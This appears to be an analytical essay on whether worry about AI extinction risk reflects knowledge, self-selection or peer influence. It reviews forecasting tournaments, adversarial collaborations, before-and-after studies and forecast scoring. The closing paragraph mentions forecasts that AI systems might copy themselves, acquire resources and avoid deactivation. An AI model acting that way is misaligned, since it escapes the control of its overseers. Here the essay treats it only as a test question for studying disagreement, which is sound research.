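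One superforecaster in the tournament wrote afterwards that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Their suspicion sounds like it came from exposure to a shared story about the history of AI. But this account comes from someone who failed to persuade them, and decades of exaggerated promises are evidence that a careful forecaster ought to consider. Another participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that people in the tournament treated the background material's estimates of around 10% as the extreme and didn't want to go higher.

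Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, published higher estimates of AI risk in September 2022 than the tournament's superforecasters gave. If forecasting skill determined views on AI, the two groups' estimates should have been closer. The gap suggests that forecasters cluster by team, much as safety researchers cluster by employer, though the teams may also have known different things about AI.

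Selection affected which superforecasters took part in the tournament, and the known refusals would have raised the group's estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger recalls that three superforecasters declined because they wouldn't enjoy forecasting risks they thought the experts were simply wrong about. Three very low answers would barely have changed the median, but more superforecasters may have declined without explaining why. Karger also thinks some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks. If he is right about both groups, the gap between their estimates in the tournament was smaller than the gap between the communities they came from.

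A follow-up in 2023 compared the two communities more directly. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, whom they found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%. The organisers had picked people who disagreed, so this gap isn't evidence of clustering. Participants then spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger believes that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments, yet the two groups' estimates remained far apart. Unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments therefore can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

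Field already has the answers needed to make the comparison among machine-learning researchers. About 30% of the academics in the survey, or around 17 people, knew at least a little about instrumental convergence. They are well-informed outsiders of a sort, and there are more than twice the number of safety researchers. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated should be close to the safety researchers' 1.57 if knowledge matters more, and close to the academics' overall 3.27 if community does.

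If the correlation outside the safety group is between −0.05 and −0.09, as in the earlier illustration, someone in that group who scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity would score only about 0.1 to 0.2 points lower on whether the risks are overstated. The safety researchers, with the same advantage in familiarity, scored 1.7 points lower. On those assumptions, knowing the idea made little difference to people who didn't work in AI safety. The assumptions could be wrong, and in a sample this small the true correlation outside the safety group could be several times stronger. It is also possible that only long study changes people's minds, in which case the 17 academics hadn't yet learned enough to count as well informed.

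## Whether people change their estimates as they learn more

If a student puts the risk at 3% before a course on AI safety and 15% afterwards, the worry she already had can't explain the 12-point increase. Asking the same people twice is therefore a stronger test than comparing different people.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

The student's teacher and classmates, or events outside the course, could still have changed her estimate more than the evidence did. If a frightening new AI system came out during the course, people who never enrolled may also have become more worried, so the comparison needs a second group who didn't take the course.

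Selection could also explain why worry grows during a course. The people who sign up may be those whose worry was already growing, and it might have kept growing without the course. Asking them several times before they start would show whether it was already growing.

Dropout can also distort the results, even when each person is compared only with their own earlier answer. Suppose 100 fellows start a safety programme with estimates of 10%. Half find it convincing and raise their estimates to 20%, while the rest lower theirs to 5%, so the average rises to 12.5%. If 10 of the convinced and 40 of the unconvinced drop out before the final survey, the remaining 50 average 17%. The programme then seems to have raised estimates by 7 points instead of 2.5.

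### Economics students and selfishness

Economists have argued for decades about whether their subject makes people selfish or attracts selfish people, and they have better data than anyone has on AI risk. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked whether learning a theory of self-interested behavior makes students act more selfishly. They had students play the prisoner's dilemma for real money. In this game each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Over 267 games, economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%.

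Frank and colleagues acknowledged that the economics majors might have been more self-interested before they chose the subject, so they also used an honesty survey to look for changes over a semester. They reported preliminary evidence that the teaching itself had an effect.

Yezer (1996) objected in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* that such a change might be an improvement. Suppose students begin the semester believing that 80% of people would return a $100 bill they found on the pavement, and finish it believing that far fewer would. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, the course has corrected a mistake. Researchers can check this by measuring how many people return the money. They can't check estimates of the risk of human extinction this way, so a before-and-after study of those estimates can show that a course changed people's minds, but not whether it improved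 their judgement.

Another weakness of the prisoner's dilemma as a test is that economics students may recognise the game from class and give the textbook answer. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, avoided this by studying real donations. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to decide whether to give 7 Swiss francs to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. The university's records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters.

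| Stage of study | Economics students who gave | Other students who gave |
|---|---|---|
| First year at university | 68.0% | 72.8% |
| Basic stage, including first years | 67.2% | 71.1% |
| Main stage | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Doctoral study | 61.3% | 60.6% |

New students made their first decision before their first lecture, and the economics students already gave less often than the others, so university teaching can't have caused that gap. But the gap was 5 points at the start and about 14 in the main stage, and the difference looks like the effect of two years of economics.

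Most of the widening seems to come from sorting. Students chose between political economics and business economics when they entered the main stage, and 66% of the first group gave, compared with 54% of the second. After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, Frey and Meier found that being in the main stage was associated with a drop in giving that was 6.9 points larger for economists than for other students. Among students who changed their decision at least once, the extra drop was only 1.6 points and could easily have been due to chance. Teaching can't have made students more selfish if they never changed their decision, so the 1.6-point figure is the better guide to its effect.

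It is also hard to measure people's views before they have studied a subject at all. In Frey and Meier's data, students who had specialised in economics at school were 3.9 points less likely to give, and Frey and Meier couldn't tell whether school had changed them or they already differed when they chose that kind of school. A survey on the first day of an AI safety fellowship would have the same problem, because most fellows have probably read the main arguments long before they apply.

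A later study of donation records from the University of Washington, *Why Are Economics Students More Selfish than the Rest?* (2009), found effects of both selection and learning, but in different students. Economics majors gave less from the start, and their courses didn't change how much they gave, while students from other departments gave less after taking economics. This makes sense if majors already thought like economists when they arrived. Studying only enthusiasts may therefore miss the effect of learning, which is a reason to study people who encounter the case for AI risk without seeking it out.

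Philosophy of religion, where most specialists are theists, has a similar problem. The philosopher Helen De Cruz surveyed academics in the field about how things such as upbringing and education had influenced their work, and concluded that these do affect their philosophical views. Surveys like hers rely on people's memories, and people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. A safety researcher who says she was always worried may be misremembering, and so may one who says she started as a sceptic. Estimates written down at the time, like the Zurich records, are much more reliable because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

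### Five minutes of reading and an hour's discussion

Field's survey of AI experts included a small experiment. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk, read a short passage that a computer assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals, Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies in general, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Because the assignment was random, neither earlier beliefs nor events outside the survey should have favoured one passage over another.

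Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect, and participants responded to the alarming passages much as they did to the *Wired* article. They responded best to Russell's excerpt. Aschenbrenner's style of argument irritated some participants, one of whom complained that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows not to extrapolate from a graph.

Field suggests that people on both sides hold coherent worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them. A simpler explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect much. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. If the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an assumption, but a reasonable one on a five-point scale), the difference between two passages would have a margin of error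 of about half a point either way. Academics and safety researchers were 1.7 points apart on whether the risks are overstated. The experiment could have detected a passage that moved academics all the way to the safety researchers' rating, but it could easily have missed one that moved them a fifth of the way.

A Harvard event in March 2026 had a larger effect. Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes before taking questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after the event, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. The change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about AI risk.

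| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning should produce this pattern, since an argument gives more new information to someone who has never heard it. Arguments that persuade people only until they study them more closely should also produce it, because people who know the usual replies are harder to persuade. The ten self-described experts might have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but only two of them changed their estimates.

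*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that people who had just listened to the talk may have felt pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously. Soares also co-wrote the paper. Forty people who answered the first survey couldn't be matched to an answer in the second, and those who disliked the talk may have been quicker to leave. More importantly, nobody surveyed the audience again a month later. If newcomers kept their higher estimates after hearing a good sceptic, that would be much better evidence of learning than estimates they gave just after hearing Soares.

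### Eight weeks with the other side

Even months of debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament barely changed either side's estimates. Readers of the results offered several explanations. Discussion tailed off as the tournament went on, AI was one subject among many, and perhaps no participant could argue well for AI risk.

The follow-up in April and May 2023 was partly a response to these objections. It involved 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. All the sceptics had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31.

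Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be unusually important, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The organisers describe no matching course of sceptical reading for the concerned group, so the test was harder on the sceptics' views.

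Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose and their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the concerned group. Five raised their estimates for substantive reasons and four lowered them. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of this. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said that governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected. Only one of the six cited an argument of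 the kind sceptics make, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own favourite argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

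Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 90% and the concerned group 88%. Their estimates of the danger over the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. They disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

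The organisers attributed this to two different starting assumptions. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. A person can understand the other side's starting point after 80 hours and still prefer her own.

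Participants also looked for future events that would change their minds. For each group, one of the most informative was whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change among people the participants trust would signal important new information. Participants might also be deferring to their peers, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

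### Whether small shifts count against expertise

The sceptics' failure to move is less surprising than it looks. People who reason consistently can't expect future evidence to push their estimate in a particular direction, since if they did, they should move it now. The average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the one they hold today. If q is the chance that someone at 0.1% will later hold an estimate of 1% or more, then

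q × 1% ≤ 0.1%, so q ≤ 10%

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that, by the sceptics' own estimates, eight weeks of study had at most a one in ten chance of raising those estimates tenfold.

Someone who thinks specialists are worried because they have studied the arguments should have expected the sceptics to change their estimates more. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in that explanation, and gives the sceptics a 50% chance of staying put if it is right and a 90% chance if the arguments carry little weight. Seeing them stay put would then lower the reader's confidence to 36%. The drop should be smaller than that, because the organisers had picked people who had already sat through months of debate without being convinced.

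Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about this. One, a superforecaster, thought it a bad sign for a complicated argument when careful people spend many hours on it and remain unconvinced. A member of the concerned group replied that failing to convince people chosen for disagreeing is very different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. A third, one of the two domain experts among the sceptics, thought the result was still somewhat informative, since the sceptics could have found holes in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. The third view seems about right to me, though the superforecasters in the original tournament barely changed their estimates either, and they had not been chosen for scepticism.

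The lack of change in estimates counts about equally against the popular sceptical theory that specialists worry because they only talk to one another. Members of the concerned group spent a median of 31 hours on a project built around well-informed opponents, and hardly any of them lowered their estimates because of what the opponents said.

Stubbornness is also normal among experts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most were arguing about questions that an experiment could help settle.

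Short lessons can sometimes change people. Frey and Meier mention an experiment in which students heard a 10 to 12 minute introduction to the economic theory of voting during a Canadian election campaign, and their turnout fell by 7 percentage points. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which talking with an AI about their own reasons substantially and durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories, which are reputed to resist evidence. In those conversations the AI could offer facts against specific claims, whereas a sceptic about AI risk who asks for similar facts mostly gets arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

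If a safety researcher learned something important in 2015, hearing it again in 2023 shouldn't change her estimate. Small shifts among people who already know the arguments are therefore weak evidence about what first formed their views. Better evidence would come from people who haven't yet heard the case for or against, and the only such group in these studies is the 16 people at Harvard who had heard little or nothing of these arguments.

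Fellowships could supply many more estimates from before and after people study the subject. No programme seems to have published any, although they would be very easy to collect. The best study would ask every applicant for an estimate, then follow up with those who narrowly got a place and those who narrowly missed one. The two groups would have started with similar interest in the subject, so a later difference between their estimates would probably come from the fellowship. Researchers would still need to test participants' knowledge to tell whether the lectures or the friendships caused the difference.

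### Changes that follow events

People who ignore each other's arguments may still respond to the same news. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on 264 members of the institute's expert panel who estimated how important AI would be by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April or May 2026. On the scale they used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

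The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17, though no one had arranged a debate. Sorting can't explain this, because the same people gave both sets of estimates. Rapid progress in AI is the obvious cause, and the superforecasters had more to revise because they had expected less progress.

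Experts could expect AI to be the technology of the century without expecting it to be dangerous, though. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe from May and June 2026 offer a starting point for a better test. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. If the Forecasting Research Institute repeats the question, it can see whether experts become more worried because they think rapid progress is more likely or because they think it is more dangerous. News about AI's abilities bears directly on how likely rapid progress is, but a change in how dangerous experts think it is would be closer to what people mean when they say that specialists have learned something about the risk.

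### Hinton and Bengio

The best-known researchers to have changed their minds are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer did. Bengio began warning about catastrophic risks around the same time.

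Both men had spent decades building AI, so they can't have entered the field because they feared it. Their reputations rested on the technology's success, which gave them a reason to stay calm. Hinton also attributed his change of mind to the unexpected speed of progress, which other people could check. Learning is therefore a better explanation for their worry than it would be for the worry of someone who joined a safety group at 19.

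Journalists are more likely to cover an AI pioneer who comes to fear the technology than a professor who quietly decides that the danger was exaggerated, so the public hears far more about the first kind of change. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 senior researchers become much more worried and another 30 become much less worried. If journalists report a third of the first group and a thirtieth of the second, readers will hear of ten researchers who became more worried and one who became less worried, although opinion as a whole hasn't moved.

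LeCun is a useful check on this, because he was famous for the same work before any of the three took a public position on extinction. He saw the same progress and still puts the risk near zero. Two of the three changed their minds, which is a high rate among people chosen for their technical achievements, but three people who have known one another for most of their careers are a very small sample. A survey could get a fairer count by taking a list of prominent researchers drawn up before 2022, finding what each had said about the risk by then, and asking all of them again, including those who never gave an interview about it.

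## Whether those who see more risk forecast better

Nobody can yet check whether Hinton or LeCun is right about extinction. But people who disagree about it also make predictions about the next few years, such as how well AI will do in a mathematics contest, and we can check those.

If specialists give high risk estimates because they understand AI better, they should also be better at predicting what it will do next. Selection and exposure alone give no reason to expect this, since someone who entered the field out of fear, or picked it up from colleagues, may know no more than other people about next year's systems. Likewise, if superforecasters doubt the danger because they weigh evidence better, the most accurate forecasters should be the least worried.

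### From benchmarks to extinction

The weak point of this test is the assumption that people who are good at predicting AI progress over two or three years are also good at judging the chance of extinction decades from now.

Forecasting accuracy is some evidence of whose risk estimates to trust, because someone who badly misjudges how fast AI improves will probably misjudge when it could become dangerous. Forecasting skill is also real and measurable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, in which scoring forecasts identified people who did much better than a baseline.

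But the same work describes extending these methods to distant questions as an open problem. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser for the claim that nobody knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The long-range questions also concern different subjects, and someone who correctly predicted in 1900 how many cars would be on the road in 1920 would not necessarily have known how many people those cars would kill.

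Most of the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is about what happens after very capable AI arrives, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about that. In the survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. So if fast progress convinced everyone that such AI was coming by 2070, the gap between the groups would still be about sixfold, down from about ninefold.

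The 2023 follow-up with sceptics and concerned participants supports the same conclusion. The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. The best one would close only about one percentage point of the roughly 25-point gap, based on their own predictions of how they would react to the answer.

### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on standard language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International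 Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, but the experts came closer every time. The experts also gave higher risk estimates, so this is what the expertise explanation predicts.

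On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts, though both groups expected too much progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI specialists also expected faster progress in their field than the superforecasters did, but they were more accurate. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about how fast their own technology will advance, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly.

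Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The institute also ran a more direct test, comparing each participant's accuracy with their risk estimates. It divided participants into four groups by the accuracy of their short-range forecasts and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

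A reader might give this result a 50% chance if superior knowledge is the main reason for high estimates, and an 80% chance if it isn't. If they began 50% confident in that explanation, they would now be 38% confident. The result is similar evidence against the idea that low estimates come from better judgement, because the most accurate participants were not noticeably less worried either.

The evidence would be stronger if all 38 questions had been about AI. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A formula that always predicted no change did better on them than individual forecasters. Someone who expects little change would score well on those questions and badly on the AI ones, while someone who expects upheaval would do the reverse, so these differences could cancel out in their overall scores. A correlation for the AI questions alone would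 avoid this. With only 169 people, chance alone can also produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so a modest link between accuracy and worry could have gone unnoticed.

The scoring may also have had little difference to detect. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and done so more freely on questions where no result would show they were wrong. That would count against the proponents. But people can also agree about the next three years and have good reasons to disagree about the next eighty. If they made the same short-range forecasts, scoring those forecasts could not show whose reasons were better.

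### Predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting one another's long-range forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already argued for this approach. In Hadshar's comparison, the fifth of each group who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower median risk estimates than the group as a whole.

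| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters: all | Superforecasters: top fifth | AI experts: all | AI experts: top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The top fifth of experts was only five people, so their medians could easily have been quite different. The top fifth of superforecasters was 16 people.

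A high score shows that someone knows what the other participants think. This has some value, because people who can predict their opponents' answers have probably listened to them and are less likely to assume that everyone shares their opinion. Hadshar also mentions evidence that high scorers tend to be more accurate on short-range questions.

Predicting other participants' forecasts well can't show that those forecasts are right. If everyone in a group makes the same mistake, the person who predicts the group best will predict the mistake. The result also depends on who is in the group. People often guess others' opinions from their own, so an expert who happened to think like a superforecaster would have found the superforecasters easier to predict and scored higher. The top experts' median for extinction, 0.24%, was close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. In a tournament made up mostly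 of safety researchers, the best predictors might have been the participants who were worried about AI.

The 2025 scoring weakens the case for using this measure as a substitute for accuracy. If the people who predicted others best were also the best judges of AI risk, one might expect those who did well on the resolved questions to be less worried too, but they weren't.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 announcement offered some evidence in the opposite direction. Several of the strongest performers in a yearly contest run by the writer Scott Alexander, including the Samotsvety team and the forecasting site Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny, that these forecasters might belong to the same community, and that people already worried about AI were more likely to notice the pattern.

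### Scoring the AI Impacts milestones

The AI Impacts survey could provide a much larger test. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year if it chose to. The milestones ranged from folding laundry to winning the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. Each respondent forecast four, giving about 250 forecasts per milestone.

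One milestone was solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It was among the few milestones that respondents as a group gave less than an even chance of being feasible within ten years. If AI reached it by the end of 2026, respondents who gave it an early date were closer to the truth than the rest.

The survey's public data should show whether the people who forecast the milestones best were also more worried about extinction, if the file keeps each person's answers together.

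In a fair test, judges who had not seen the risk estimates would first decide which of the 39 milestones AI had reached by a fixed date, such as the end of 2026. The test would have to include the milestones AI had missed, because a score based only on successes would reward people for saying "soon" every time. If AI had reached 25 milestones, for example, someone who expected all 39 by 2025 would look perfect on those 25 but be wrong about the other 14.

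Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities per milestone. Analysts could fit a curve through these, as Grace and colleagues did, and read off the person's probability for each milestone by the chosen date. They would then have to adjust for the form of the question, because half the respondents supplied probabilities for fixed years and the others supplied years for fixed probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-years group gave an even chance within 34 years and the other group within 17. Without an adjustment, much of the apparent difference in skill would come from which version people got.

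Scores on four milestones measure one person's skill poorly, but the large sample compensates for this. Among the 2,704 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, chance would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.04. The analysis would probably detect a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry, even if noise in the scores shrank it to 0.06.

### One fast period

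The most serious objection to scoring people on their forecasts of recent AI progress is that the safety community may attract people who already expect AI to advance quickly. Suppose half of all people expect fast progress and half expect slow progress, and nobody has any evidence either way. If 90% of the people who join the safety community expect fast progress, then 90% of its members will be right if progress is fast and wrong if it is slow, even though they understand AI no better than anyone else.

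Asking more questions about the same period doesn't solve this. All four AI results in the tournament came out high largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If errors on the four questions had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as only about 1.2 independent questions. A single ratio of 2.5, the average, would leave a reader who began undecided about which group understood AI progress better 71% confident in the experts. If the four results were independent, their ratios would multiply to about 65, and the same reader would become 98% confident.

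Superforecasters can also benefit from this kind of luck. Forecasters who habitually expect little change will build a good record on questions where little changes, but that record is poor evidence that they can judge a technology that is changing fast.

Two checks would help to distinguish knowledge from a habit of expecting fast progress that happened to be right. The first is whether people correctly predicted the order of milestones. Someone who expects fast progress in general will predict earlier dates for everything, but that expectation is no help in judging whether AI will prove publishable theorems before it can wire a house. The second is to look at the reasons people gave. In 2022, some tournament teams argued that scaling laws might hold, meaning that AI would keep improving predictably as developers used more computing power and data. If people who gave that reason also predicted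 which tests would improve most, luck would be a poor explanation for their accuracy.

Applied to the AI Impacts milestones, the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Overall timing, to the end of 2026 | Which milestones come first |
|---|---|---|
| High estimates come from knowledge of AI | More worried people are closer | More worried people do better |
| Low estimates come from knowledge of AI | Less worried people are closer | Less worried people do better |
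| People chose the field because they were worried | No difference | No difference |
| People chose the field because they expected fast progress | More worried people are closer, if progress was fast | No difference |
| People absorbed their colleagues' views | Depends on what the colleagues expected | No difference, unless colleagues passed on real knowledge |

Forecasts from another period would also help. AI Impacts first asked about 18 of these milestones in 2016, and by the later surveys the predicted dates for 15 of them had moved back. If that was because progress on those tasks disappointed researchers, people who expected fast progress in 2016 looked wrong for some years.

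The next few years should provide a better test, because superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform most professionals at non-physical work by 2047, and the median expert by 2050. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that it hopes to identify the most accurate members of this panel and see what they believe about other topics.

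Questions about dangerous behaviour would be more relevant than questions about speed. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics gave roughly a 1% chance that by 2030 an independent evaluator would find that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group also considered this question one of the most informative, so either outcome will test beliefs much closer to the disagreement than a score on a mathematics exam would.
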